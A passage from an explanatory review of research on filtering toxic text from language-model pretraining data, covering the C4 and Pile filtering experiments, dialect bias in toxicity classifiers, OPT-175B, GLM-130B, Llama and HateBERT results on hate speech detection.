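Some of this would happen even if the detector were no worse than before. Suppose a detector catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of a model's 1,000 outputs are toxic, the detector raises 80 correct alarms and 9 false ones. If only 5 are toxic, it raises 4 correct alarms and about 10 false ones.

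Perspective mistakenly gave a toxicity score of 0.90 to a description of a beer with "a hint of spiciness" and 0.95 to an advertisement for double bass lessons. Five of the seven examples in the paper's main list contain a word such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", a bowing technique, whose first four letters spell a slur for Hispanic people. This may have caused the high scores. Perspective also selected the training data, so it may well have removed some harmless beer reviews from C4.

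The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the standard model's outputs that scored above 0.5, but in 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's. One researcher read 50 continuations to estimate how many were false alarms, and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

Perspective's scores also differed from the raters' on dialect. When the standard model continued tweets in African American English, Perspective flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 72% of them, compared with 59% for White-aligned tweets. The raters' average toxicity scores were almost the same for both, at 0.11 and 0.10. The two measures are not directly comparable, because Perspective's figure depends on the most toxic of 25 continuations and the raters saw only 100 texts for each model and dialect. Still, the gap in Perspective's results may come largely from how it scores the dialect.

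The raters' judgements are also limited because their instructions did not specify whether to count sarcasm, quoted insults or reclaimed slurs as toxic. In these cases, the answer depends on register and intent.

### Detoxifying a model after pretraining

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, also found that detoxification disproportionately harmed performance on African American English. However, they applied four methods to an already pretrained GPT-2 rather than filtering its pretraining data. One method fine-tuned the model on non-toxic comments. The other three intervened as the model generated text, by steering its activations, adjusting its word probabilities with a second model, or generating ten continuations and keeping the least toxic. These three left the model's weights unchanged, so their results cannot show what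 a model fails to learn when text is missing from its training data.

The study controlled for meaning better than DeepMind's did, because its test tweets came in pairs, an original in African American English and a rewrite in White-aligned English with roughly the same meaning. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times higher on the African American English versions. As Xu and colleagues increased the strength of the method that used a second model, that ratio grew, reaching nearly 400 at the most extreme setting. Perplexity also rose disproportionately on African American English with the other methods they measured.

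Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations with those of the original GPT-2. Quality fell further when the opening was in African American English, especially in how well the continuation stayed on topic. In one example, a speaker confronts a man for disrespecting a woman and tells him "I may be a virgin". The steered model continued this White-aligned version with "in order to get him to leave me alone". The African American English version has "I might be a Virgin", which the model continued with "in heaven and he was like, 'Oh you're from Michigan'".

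Going off topic like this resembles a failure of understanding more than a rise in perplexity does. But steering can push a model off topic even when it has represented the opening correctly. Xu and colleagues blame the labelled data behind all four methods, in which annotators unfamiliar with African American English too often marked it as toxic.

### Evidence from newer models

Both 2021 studies used models that are now obsolete. Three studies from 2026 find that newer systems still treat dialects differently, but none replicates the DeepMind experiment, because none pretrained models on both filtered and unfiltered text.

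*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested nine open models on reasoning problems written in both standard and African American English. All nine had a higher loss on the African American English versions, by 0.56 on average. In a related test, the dialect lowered the accuracy of the models' answers by only about three percentage points, so the models could evidently still interpret most of the wording they predicted less well.

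Models' grasp of tone may suffer more. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six chat models labeled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Translating a tweet into standard English changed the label in 13% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. This count includes only tweets whose label stayed the same when the researchers translated them back into African American English, which rules out much of the error from translation.

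False alarms also persist. In *Not Safe for All* (2026), a filter for image-generation prompts flagged 32.4% of harmless prompts in African American English, compared with 15.6% in standard English. But it flagged harmless prompts in Jamaican English less often than those in standard English.

The closest recent work on training is *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which compared raw web text with several filtered versions. The smallest models did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on raw text, but at one billion parameters the raw text gave the lowest loss. The filters selected for qualities such as English and low repetition rather than politeness, and the comparison used average loss, so it doesn't show whether a modern toxicity filter would still raise loss more in one dialect than another. The benchmark *Paloma* (2023) would make that easy to check,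 because its test texts include tweets in African American and White-aligned English, chosen to reveal such disparities.

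## The 28-model filtering experiment of 2023

The DeepMind study mainly measured how well filtered models predicted text and how often they wrote toxic text. Longpre and colleagues tested how well models recognise toxic text more directly in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained models on corpora cleaned in different ways, fine-tuned the models on the same labelled examples of abuse, and compared how well each distinguished abusive text from harmless text.

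The paper covers 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters. Some were trained on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022 to test whether the age of the training data matters. The others were used to test toxicity filters, quality filters and the removal of whole sources such as books.

### The corpora and the filters

One of the two corpora was C4 without the word-list step. Unlike DeepMind's standard model, the unfiltered C4 model therefore learned from pages with swearing. The other was the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, including web pages, books, medical papers, court opinions, computer code and film subtitles.

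Longpre and colleagues scored documents with Perspective and removed those above 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3, training a separate model for each threshold. They also tested a filter based on the Shutterstock word list that C4's builders had used. On C4, they tried an inverse filter as well, which removed documents scoring below 0.06, about 8% of the text.

These thresholds are not comparable with DeepMind's. A threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of C4 in this experiment, but Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6% of C4's documents scored that high. This is partly because DeepMind's copy had already been filtered with the word list. The 24% also seems to be a share of the text rather than of the documents. The word list removed 21% of C4 in this experiment, which matches the share of text it removed in Dodge and colleagues' count, not the share of documents (8%). Highly toxic documents in C4 were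 about 2.5 times as long as the average, so they make up a larger share of the text than of the documents.

The two teams may also have scored long documents differently. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service read only the first 501 characters of any input, an undocumented limit. The paper also disputes that a score of 0.8 means eight in ten readers would object, because Jigsaw normalized the scores against a dataset that was half toxic. The share of text removed is therefore a better guide to a filter's strictness than its threshold.

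### Three tests of abuse detection

Social Bias Frames is a collection of posts, mostly from social media, labeled for whether each is offensive and what stereotype it implies. Longpre and colleagues used the offensiveness labels. ToxiGen consists of machine-written statements about minority groups, and its hostile statements are mostly subtle. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of moderation on the streaming site Twitch, describes ToxiGen as mostly implicit hate and speculates that Social Bias Frames contains more racial slurs.

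DynaHate is an adversarial dataset built in four rounds. Writers composed messages to fool a hate speech classifier, developers retrained the classifier on the results, and the writers tried again. Longpre and colleagues tested their models on the third and fourth rounds. Many entries have a near-identical counterpart with the opposite label. In an invented example, "It makes me so happy when immigrants get sent home" is hateful, while "It makes me so happy when immigrants get to stay" is not. A classifier that relies on individual words will do badly on such pairs.

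Each model was fine-tuned separately on each dataset for 10,000 steps, with 128 examples per step. DynaHate has about 40,000 entries, so each model made roughly thirty passes over its labeled examples.

The measure was AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that a model gives a higher toxicity score to a randomly chosen abusive example than to a randomly chosen harmless one. On the paper's scale, random guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100.

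### Results on C4

The table gives the AUC on each test. The last two columns show the average percentage change in detection and in toxic output, relative to the unfiltered model.

| Filter | Text kept (%) | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate round 3 | DynaHate round 4 | Detection | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse, 0.06 | 92.2 | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
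| None | 100 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 97.7 | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 94.9 | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 85.8 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 75.8 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 60.8 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Word list | 78.6 | 89.8 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.8 | −1.8 | −25.6 |

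The detection score for the 0.3 threshold is the mean percentage change across four tests. On Social Bias Frames, AUC fell from 91.2 to 89.4, a drop of 1.97%. The drops on the other three tests were 0.99%, 7.75% and 10.21%. The mean drop is 5.23%, which the paper reports as −5.2.

DynaHate accounts for 86% of that total, partly because it supplies two of the four tests. If each dataset counted once, the drop would be 4.0%.

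Filtering lowered detection scores only slightly until it became very strict. At the 0.5 threshold, which removed a quarter of the corpus, no test score fell by more than about two points. At the stricter 0.3 threshold, the score on DynaHate's fourth round was 8.6 points below the unfiltered model's. The model trained on data filtered at 0.3 rated a harmless message as more hateful than a hateful one in about 24 of every 100 pairs, compared with 16 for the unfiltered model.

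Scores on ToxiGen never fell by more than a point. This is a little surprising, since implicit abuse might seem the hardest kind to learn from labels alone. One possible reason is that toxicity filters miss much implicit hostility, so plenty of it remained in the filtered models' training data. Another is that ToxiGen's sentences came from a language model, and a fine-tuned classifier may partly have learned how that model writes when prompted to be hostile.

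Filtering the Pile hurt detection less. The detection scores at the five thresholds, from loosest to strictest, were −0.5, −0.9, −1.0, −1.6 and −2.7, and the word list scored −1.6. The strictest filter removed about as large a share of the Pile as of C4, but the score on DynaHate's fourth round fell only from 84.1 to 81.3. The large loss on C4 therefore depended on the combination of extreme filtering, adversarial examples and that particular corpus.

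### The effect on toxic output

Toxic output fell much more than detection did. Longpre and colleagues gave the models, without fine-tuning them, openings from Gehman and colleagues' test and sampled 25 continuations of each. For non-toxic openings, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 41.8% with unfiltered data to 19.8% at the strictest threshold. For toxic openings, it fell from 84.6% to 55.0%. On a third test, with prompts about gender, race and religion, the share of toxic continuations fell from 3.9% to 1.2%.

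A developer who cares mainly about what a base model writes might find this trade-off worthwhile, especially at the 0.5 threshold, which cut toxic output by 35% and detection by 1.8%. The word list reduced detection by the same amount but cut toxic output by only 26%. On the Pile, however, the two filters performed almost identically, even though the word list removed 50% more text.

Longpre and colleagues give the opposite advice. They suggest that developers prioritize detection during pretraining, since instruction tuning and other later methods can reduce toxic output. The argument is reasonable for a company that controls the finished product but weaker for one that publishes a base model, which others may use without any later safeguards.

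The fall in toxic output is also less certain than the fall in detection. The experiment used Perspective both to filter the training documents and to score the models' output. Hartmann and colleagues object to this because any mistake in the filter recurs in the test. If Perspective misses polite contempt, the filter leaves it in the corpus and the test does not count it in the output. The detection tests avoid this problem because their labels did not come from Perspective.

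### Less abuse or less text

Strict filters remove a lot of text, so the filtered models may have become worse at detecting abuse simply because they had less to learn from. Longpre and colleagues raise this possibility for their question-answering tests, on which the strictest C4 filter lowered the average score by 2.7%. A model trained on a random 61% of C4, the share that filter kept, would have tested this most directly, but they did not report one.

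The paper lists the same training settings for all its 1.5-billion-parameter models, filtered or not: 88,064 steps, each with 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 185 billion tokens in total. Dodge and colleagues counted about 198 billion tokens in C4 without the word-list step, so the 61% left by the strictest filter would be roughly 120 billion. The most strictly filtered model therefore made about one and a half passes over its corpus, while the unfiltered model made about one.

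Repetition on this scale does little harm to general ability. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters for four passes over 44 billion tokens of C4. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. They measured prediction and general tasks rather than abuse detection, but half a repeated pass seems unlikely to damage abuse detection in particular.

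### Removing whole sources

Longpre and colleagues also trained nine models on the Pile, each with one group of sources removed. These models offer a better test of whether the amount of text matters, because the sources differ widely in size and content. The table shows the percentage of text removed and the average percentage changes in detection and toxic output.

| Source removed | Text removed (%) | Detection | Toxic output |
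|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 26.9 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Medical papers | 14.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Other academic papers | 12.9 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Legal text | 9.0 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| OpenWeb (pages linked from Reddit) | 6.9 | −1.5 | −5.2 |
| Books | 6.9 | −1.3 | −6.2 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1 | −0.4 | +4.2 |
| "Social" | 1.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

Removing the code and mathematics cut nearly a fifth of the text and, if anything, slightly improved detection. Detection fell by more than 1% when books or OpenWeb were removed, although each made up far less of the text. The figure for books may be too low, since the paper's inventory lists them at 118 of the Pile's 825 gigabytes, or 14%, but even that is a smaller share than the code and mathematics.

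The kind of text clearly matters more than the amount. Removing Common Crawl, books and OpenWeb caused the three largest falls in question answering, of 4.8%, 2.7% and 1.4% respectively. These sources contain the highest concentration of text that Perspective flags, but they are also the most varied, so the falls don't show that losing the abuse made the difference. Taking out novels, for example, removes many insults but also a lot of dialogue in which one character misjudges another.

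The "social" row, which looks the most relevant to register, is an odd mixture of European Parliament proceedings, emails from the energy company Enron, technical chat logs, posts from a technology news site, and film and YouTube subtitles. It is also tiny. OpenWeb contains pages that Reddit users linked to, not their conversations. Most of the Pile's informal talk was probably in Common Crawl, so the experiment never removed banter without also removing much else.

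### Quality filters

The quality filters are the strongest evidence that having less text does not explain the drop. Longpre and colleagues filtered C4 with the classifier that Google had used for its GLaM and PaLM models. This classifier favors pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They trained four models on increasingly strict selections, which kept 91%, 84%, 73% and 46% of the text. The detection scores, in the same order, were −0.1, +1.1, +1.2 and +1.8.

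The paper's main text reports that quality filtering improves a model's ability to identify toxicity by about 2%, but the caption above the full figures states that filtering reduces it. The figures agree with the main text. On DynaHate's fourth round, for example, the strictest quality filter raised the score from 83.5 to 86.6. The caption's opening closely resembles that of the toxicity table and may be a copying error.

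A model can therefore become better at detecting abuse even after more than half its training corpus is removed. The two kinds of filter remove quite different text. In both corpora, documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than documents with low toxicity scores, and books were the most profane part of the Pile and among the best written. A quality filter probably discards a lot of advertising and repetition but keeps violent novels, whereas a toxicity filter would discard the novels and keep the advertising.

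This leaves two explanations for the harm from toxicity filters. It may have come from removing the abuse itself or from removing the long, well-written documents in which some of it appears. The experiment cannot fully separate the two. Under the strictest C4 filter, detection fell by about twice as much as question answering, which suggests that part of the loss was specific to detection. But percentage changes in AUC and in question-answering scores are not really comparable.

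The quality results also complicate the worry about informal language, because quality filters probably remove more casual text than toxicity filters do, yet they did no visible harm here. However, all three tests measure only whether a model can identify a single short text as offensive or hateful. They don't measure whether it can tell if "you daft bastard" came from a friend, so a model could get worse at recognizing banter without its scores falling.

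Toxic output rose by 7% to 11% under the four quality filters. It also rose by 10% under an inverse quality filter, which removed the best-rated 27% of the text and lowered toxicity detection by 0.9%. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single quality score can't explain this pattern.

### The inverse filter

The paper recommends that developers who want a model to detect toxicity well deliberately apply an inverse toxicity filter. Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025) pass the finding on to practitioners in *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*. The finding rests on a single model, trained on C4.

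The inverse filter removed 8% of the harmless text, which raised the share of C4 above the 0.5 threshold only slightly, from 24.2% to about 26.2%. Such a small increase in toxic text seems unlikely to explain the 1.4% improvement in detection. The model also improved by 1.7% on question answering. Perhaps the documents that score below 0.06 are mostly dull and formulaic, and removing them helps any model.

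Longpre and colleagues write that the inverse filter gave the best detection on every dataset, but this is true only among the toxicity filters. The strictest quality filter did slightly better on Social Bias Frames and DynaHate's fourth round, equally well on ToxiGen, and 0.1 points worse on DynaHate's third round. The quality filter also increased toxic output less (9.6% against 15.6%). On these figures, a developer who wants a good abuse detector has no particular reason to choose the inverse filter.

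### One run per filter

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that, because pretraining is expensive, they had to plan their experiments in advance without repeating them. Two models trained on identical data will differ somewhat by chance, for example because they start from different random weights. With one model per filter, it is hard to tell how much of a small difference the filter caused.

The paper gives two sets of scores for the unfiltered C4 model, one beside the toxicity filters and the other beside the quality filters. The two sets should match, but the scores are 91.2 and 93.1 on Social Bias Frames, and 89.0 and 87.4 on DynaHate's third round. The difference may come from repeating the pretraining or only the fine-tuning. Either way, scores can differ by nearly two points with no change in the data, and most of the milder filters' effects on individual tests are no larger than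 that.

The averages vary less because the discrepancies partly cancel out. With the other set of baseline scores, the average is −5.1 instead of −5.2 for the strictest toxicity filter, and +1.5 instead of +1.4 for the inverse filter.

The order of the results also makes chance a poor explanation for the overall trend. On both corpora, average detection got worse with each stricter threshold. If the filters had no effect, five models would fall into that order once in 120 attempts, and two sets of five would both do so about once in 14,400.

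Chance could plausibly explain part of the largest drop. Between the 0.5 and 0.3 thresholds, the score on DynaHate's fourth round fell by 6.3 points for C4 but by only 1.5 for the Pile. The larger fall comes from a single model, and a second run might well show a smaller one. A cautious reading is that ordinary filtering reduces detection by a percent or two, and that very strict filtering reduces it more, by an amount that is still uncertain.

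### Why labels did not close the gap

The filtered models did worse at detection even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning, so labels did not fully replace what pretraining had left out. Longpre and colleagues did not measure detection before fine-tuning, so it is unknown how much fine-tuning narrowed the gap, if at all. They also did not test the models by asking them whether a text was abusive, which is how many people now use a chatbot for moderation, but they suspect the results would be similar.

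In the experiment on data age, performance fell by an average of 2.8 points when the fine-tuning text was a year older or newer than the test, and by 0.4 points when the pretraining text was. Fine-tuning did not erase the effect of the pretraining text's age, but the age of the fine-tuning text mattered about seven times as much.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compared models pretrained with and without viral proteins, both before and after fine-tuning. It scored them by how well their predictions matched the ranking in laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match. The filtered model began 0.116 behind on viral proteins and was still 0.063 behind after both models had the same fine-tuning, so the labelled examples closed a little under half of the gap. Training the filtered model on the withheld sequences before fine-tuning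 left no measurable gap. Proteins are very different from insults, but the result shows that filtering can leave a gap that a modest set of labels does not close, even though training on the withheld data does.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, suggest why abuse might be especially hard to learn this way. They removed medical text from the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, then trained probes to tell medical words from other words. The filtered models did almost as well as unfiltered ones, and the difference shrank as the models grew. This result appears to contradict the finding about toxicity.

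Rathi and Radford argue that medical text is easier for a filtered model to recognize than toxic text, because the model can identify it by its unfamiliarity. Toxic text consists mostly of words the model has seen many times in harmless settings, so unfamiliarity is little help. When they tested the filtered models on a finer distinction within medicine, between neurology papers and infectious disease papers, the models struggled. Telling an affectionate "bastard" from a hostile one is a similarly fine distinction. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) similarly suggests that filtering works well against precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, and less well against general tendencies such as toxicity.

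### Model size and later work

A model with 1.5 billion parameters is small by current standards, and it is unclear how the result would change in a larger one. A larger model might learn more from the little abuse that gets past a filter. On the other hand, the larger models in the experiment depended more on the age of their pretraining data. A year's mismatch lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 0.4 points on average and a 20-million-parameter model's by less than 0.1.

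*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that filtering helped the smallest models but not the larger ones. Its filters did not target toxicity, but the result is a further reason for caution because it shows that a ranking of filters at one model size may not hold at another.

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole comparison, with several filters, matched fine-tuning and tests of detection, on a larger model. Experiments with other designs partly support its findings. DeepMind had earlier found results in the same direction using a classifier on the activations of filtered and unfiltered models, and Li and colleagues found that adding toxic text to a small model's training data made toxicity easier to detect in its activations.

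The experiment will soon be difficult to repeat exactly. Jigsaw changed the model behind Perspective over the years without version numbers, and the service closes at the end of 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million snippets, but these come from toxicity datasets and benchmarks, not from whole pretraining corpora. A new experiment would have to use a different classifier. It could also add a model trained on a random sample of the same size and a second run of each filter, both of which the 2023 experiment lacked.

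## Models that kept or sought out unmoderated forum text

Longpre and colleagues measured the effect of removing toxic text from a corpus. Between 2021 and 2023, several other teams kept such text or sought out more of it, and some said it made their models better at detecting hate speech. Their models are now obsolete, and most of the comparisons can't show that the text caused the improvement.

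### OPT-175B and its Reddit threads

Meta built OPT-175B as an open counterpart to GPT-3, OpenAI's model of the same size. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report training it on news, books, parts of the Pile and Pushshift, a large archive of Reddit comments. They kept only the longest chain of replies from each Reddit thread, which cut the Reddit data by about two-thirds. They removed duplicates but describe no toxicity filter.

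They tested the model on ETHOS, a set of 998 YouTube and Reddit comments that Mollas, Chrysopoulou and colleagues (2021) collected and had crowdworkers label for hate speech. The prompts came from *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3*, in which Chiu, Collins and Alexander (2021) asked GPT-3 whether comments were racist or sexist. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, a one-shot prompt adds one labelled example, and a few-shot prompt adds several. None of these prompts changes the model's weights, so the test measures what a base model can do without fine-tuning.

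The table gives F1 scores for OPT-175B, for Davinci (the largest GPT-3 model) and for GLM-130B, a Chinese-English model released later in 2022.

| Prompt | GPT-3 Davinci | OPT-175B | GLM-130B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.628 | 0.667 | 0.688 |
| One-shot | 0.616 | 0.713 | 0.791 |
| Few-shot, two answers | 0.354 | 0.759 | 0.797 |
| Few-shot, three answers | 0.672 | 0.812 | 0.858 |

OPT-175B beat Davinci with every prompt. Zhang and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that the "unmoderated social media discussions" in the training text helped OPT-175B recognize hate speech. The other is that they could reach Davinci only through OpenAI's online interface, which may have included safety controls that the original GPT-3 lacked.

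The scores in the table are less reliable than they look. Chiu and colleagues used 120 comments for the first three kinds of prompt, half of them hateful. On such a set, a model that always answered "yes" would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.667. If Zhang and colleagues kept the same balance, OPT-175B's zero-shot score is the same as it would have been had the model labeled every comment hateful.

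The widest gap, 0.759 for OPT-175B against 0.354 for Davinci, depends on an oddly low Davinci score. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on a balanced set. Chiu and colleagues had measured Davinci at 0.62 to 0.68 with a similar few-shot prompt. Those scores would cut OPT-175B's lead from 41 points to between 8 and 14. Davinci's low score may reflect the interface, or how it handled that particular prompt, more than an inability to recognize hate speech.

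Small changes to a prompt can have a large effect on a model's score. Chiu and colleagues kept the instruction the same but tried ten different sets of three examples, and Davinci's F1 on sexist comments ranged from 0.32 to 0.78.

OPT-175B may also have been trained on some of the comments in ETHOS, though not on their labels. Mollas and colleagues took their Reddit comments from the Pushshift archive, choosing forums such as Incels and The_Donald, and OPT-175B's Reddit text came from the same archive. Even if that text did not include the test comments, it may have included similar language from the same forums. Zhang and colleagues searched their corpus for overlap with a dialogue test on which OPT-175B did surprisingly well and found none, but they mention no such search for ETHOS.

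The Reddit text may also have had drawbacks. OPT-175B wrote toxic continuations more often than Davinci or PaLM, a Google model, and scored slightly worse than Davinci on a test of stereotypes (69.5 against 67.2, where lower is better). Zhang and colleagues suspect that unmoderated text made the model more likely both to produce toxic language and to detect it.

### GLM-130B and the limits of comparing large models

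Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), of Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI, give a similar explanation for their results in *GLM-130B*. They suggest that text from online forums and social media, such as Hacker News, Stack Exchange and the Pile's web pages, gave the model the background knowledge to identify hate speech. They also credit the 5% of pretraining that used datasets rewritten as instructions, which may have taught the model to answer such questions.

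Hacker News and Stack Exchange are unlikely places for a model to learn about hate speech, because both are moderated and most of the discussion is technical. When Longpre and colleagues removed a group of sources that included Hacker News from the Pile, detection barely changed, whereas removing the web pages lowered it by 1.9%. If forum text helped GLM-130B, that text probably came from the web pages.

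GLM-130B is also an exception to the link that Zhang and colleagues suspected between detecting toxic language and producing it. It scored higher than Davinci on ETHOS, a hate speech detection benchmark, but wrote less toxic text when given the same openings.

Its lead over OPT-175B is weak evidence that it is better. On 120 comments, a score of around 0.75 has a standard error of roughly four points, and the models' scores differ by two to eight points. Zeng and colleagues also reworded two of the few-shot prompts.

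Even a much larger test of these three models could not isolate the effect of forum text, because they differ in too many other ways. GLM-130B has a different architecture from the other two, was trained on Chinese and English in equal parts, and had instruction-following tasks in its pretraining. OPT-175B closely copies GPT-3's design, but its whole corpus is different, not just the Reddit text. To isolate the effect of that text, Meta would have had to train a second OPT-175B without it. Training the first took 992 specialized chips and at least 35 restarts over two months, which is probably why Meta did not train another.

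### Meta's change of policy after Llama 2

The year after OPT-175B, Meta made limited filtering a stated policy. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta did no additional filtering of the pretraining datasets, so that the model would be more widely usable, for example in classifying hate speech, and to avoid "the accidental demographic erasure sometimes caused by over-scrubbing". The word "additional" matters because the datasets may already have had some cleaning before Meta used them.

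As a third reason, they report that models pretrained on less aggressively filtered text needed fewer examples in post-training to reach reasonable safety. A model that already represents abuse well might plausibly need less teaching about which requests to decline. But the researchers give no figures for this claim or for hate speech classification. They cite Welbl and colleagues and Xu and colleagues in support, but those groups studied toxic output and dialect, not how many safety examples a model needs.

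Under this policy, about 0.2% of the English documents in Meta's corpus scored 0.5 or higher on a toxicity classifier, which is less than one might expect. But Meta scored each line separately and averaged the scores, which hides isolated abuse. If one line in a twenty-line forum thread scores 1 and the others score 0, the thread scores 0.05. The figure therefore counts documents that are toxic overall and doesn't measure how many contain an insult.

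Before post-training, Llama 2 produced toxic text no less often than its competitors. On prompts from ToxiGen, 21% to 26% of its outputs were toxic, depending on the model's size, compared with 22% to 23% for the first Llama. The researchers speculate that the light filtering of the training data was responsible, and they warn developers not to use the base models without further safety work.

The team behind Falcon, another open model of 2023, also worried about over-filtering but still removed adult pages. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) explains that they filtered these pages by web address alone, using a list of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in the address. They ignored the wording of the page because content filters had removed too much text by minorities and too many legal and medical pages. An argument full of swearing on a cycling forum would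 therefore pass this filter.

Meta had changed its policy by the following year. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company removed sites that its safety standards ranked as harmful, along with known adult sites. To catch adult sites missing from its lists, it counted "dirty words", a method it credits to the makers of C4. The count was meant to remove pornography, and it is less strict than C4's rule, which removed any page containing a single listed word. The effect on ordinary swearing depends on how many of these words a page can contain before the filter removes it. Meta also selected pages with a quality classifier trained on judgments by Llama 2's chat model.

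### HateBERT

Meta measured toxicity in Llama 2's corpus with a version of HateBERT, a model that came from a more controlled experiment with abusive text. Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) started from BERT, which Google had trained on Wikipedia and books, and continued its pretraining on comments from Reddit communities banned for hosting offensive, abusive or hateful content.

HateBERT was trained on about 1.5 million forum messages from 2012 to 2015, or 44 million tokens. It went through them 100 times, predicting words that the researchers had hidden. Only 17% of the messages contained a word from a list of strongly offensive terms. The rest were presumably a mixture of implicit abuse and ordinary chat among people who liked that sort of forum.

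The extra training changed the model's predictions. For a sentence beginning "Women are", BERT's top three completions were "excluded", "encouraged" and "included", while HateBERT's were all insults.

Caselli and colleagues fine-tuned both models on three sets of labelled tweets, with the same settings, to test whether recognition had changed too. OffensEval counts a tweet as offensive if it contains any profanity or targeted insult. AbusEval labels the same tweets more strictly, excluding swearing that is not aimed at anyone. HatEval counts only hate speech against women and migrants. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for abusive and harmless tweets, over five runs.

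| Test | BERT | HateBERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.006 |
| AbusEval | 0.727 | 0.765 | 0.038 |
| HatEval | 0.480 | 0.516 | 0.036 |

The gain on OffensEval is no larger than the variation between runs, while the gain on AbusEval is about five times that variation. Both use the same tweets, so the difference must come from the labels. Training on abusive forums hardly helped the model find offensive tweets in general, many of which it could presumably catch by their swear words, but it did help the model separate insults from mere swearing. This is close to telling a hostile "bastard" from a harmless one, so the result is some of the better evidence that exposure to abuse helps a model judge intent. But it comes from a single set of tweets, and BERT had more room to improve on the harder labels.

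The researchers then tested each fine-tuned model on the datasets it had not been trained on.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | BERT | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | AbusEval | 0.726 | 0.750 |
| OffensEval | HatEval | 0.545 | 0.547 |
| AbusEval | OffensEval | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| AbusEval | HatEval | 0.611 | 0.624 |
| HatEval | OffensEval | 0.572 | 0.543 |
| HatEval | AbusEval | 0.590 | 0.555 |

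HateBERT did better than BERT in four cases, two of them very narrowly, and worse in both cases where fine-tuning had used HatEval. After fine-tuning on HatEval, it found only 18% of the offensive tweets in OffensEval, compared with BERT's 22%. HatEval labels an insult as harmless unless its target is a woman or a migrant, and HateBERT may have learned this narrow rule more thoroughly. Caselli and colleagues likewise attribute the pattern to how specific each dataset's definition is.

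The table also gives reason to doubt HatEval as a test. Both models scored much higher on it after training on AbusEval than after training on HatEval's own examples, when HateBERT scored only 0.516. HatEval's training and test portions evidently don't match well, so HateBERT's gain on HatEval deserves less weight than its gain on AbusEval.

### Abuse or just social media

BERT and HateBERT have the same architecture, starting weights and fine-tuning, which makes comparing them far cleaner than comparing OPT-175B with GPT-3. As Caselli and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison still doesn't separate the effect of abusive language from that of social media language, because the extra training moved the model towards both. BERT had learned from encyclopedia articles and books, so a million and a half polite social media comments might also have helped it to read tweets.

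Gokhale, Kane and colleagues (2022) ran the missing control in *Spread Love Not Hate*, using Hindi and Marathi. They collected about 40 million tweets in each language and used existing classifiers to select the million most hateful and the million least hateful. They then continued pretraining a BERT model on each of these sets, on a million random tweets, and on the whole collection. The table shows macro F1 on five hate speech tests after fine-tuning, as a percentage averaged over five runs.

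| Test | No extra training | Most hateful | Random | Least hateful | All 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MahaHate, two labels (Marathi) | 89.75 | 89.47 | 89.52 | 89.57 | 89.93 |
| MahaHate, four labels (Marathi) | 79.55 | 78.49 | 79.15 | 78.88 | 79.71 |
| HASOC (Marathi) | 86.76 | 87.53 | 86.71 | 86.52 | 87.63 |
| HASOC (Hindi) | 75.99 | 73.98 | 75.39 | 74.60 | 77.23 |
| CONSTRAINT (Hindi) | 46.49 | 45.18 | 46.12 | 48.81 | 50.80 |

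Of the three sets of one million tweets, the hateful set gave the worst result on four of the five tests. Gokhale and colleagues conclude that hateful text is helpful but no better than other tweets, and that HateBERT's gains may come from adapting to social media. Even "helpful" is generous, because training on the hateful tweets beat a multilingual baseline model but lowered the starting models' scores on four of the five tests. Only training on the full 40 million tweets improved those scores on all five.

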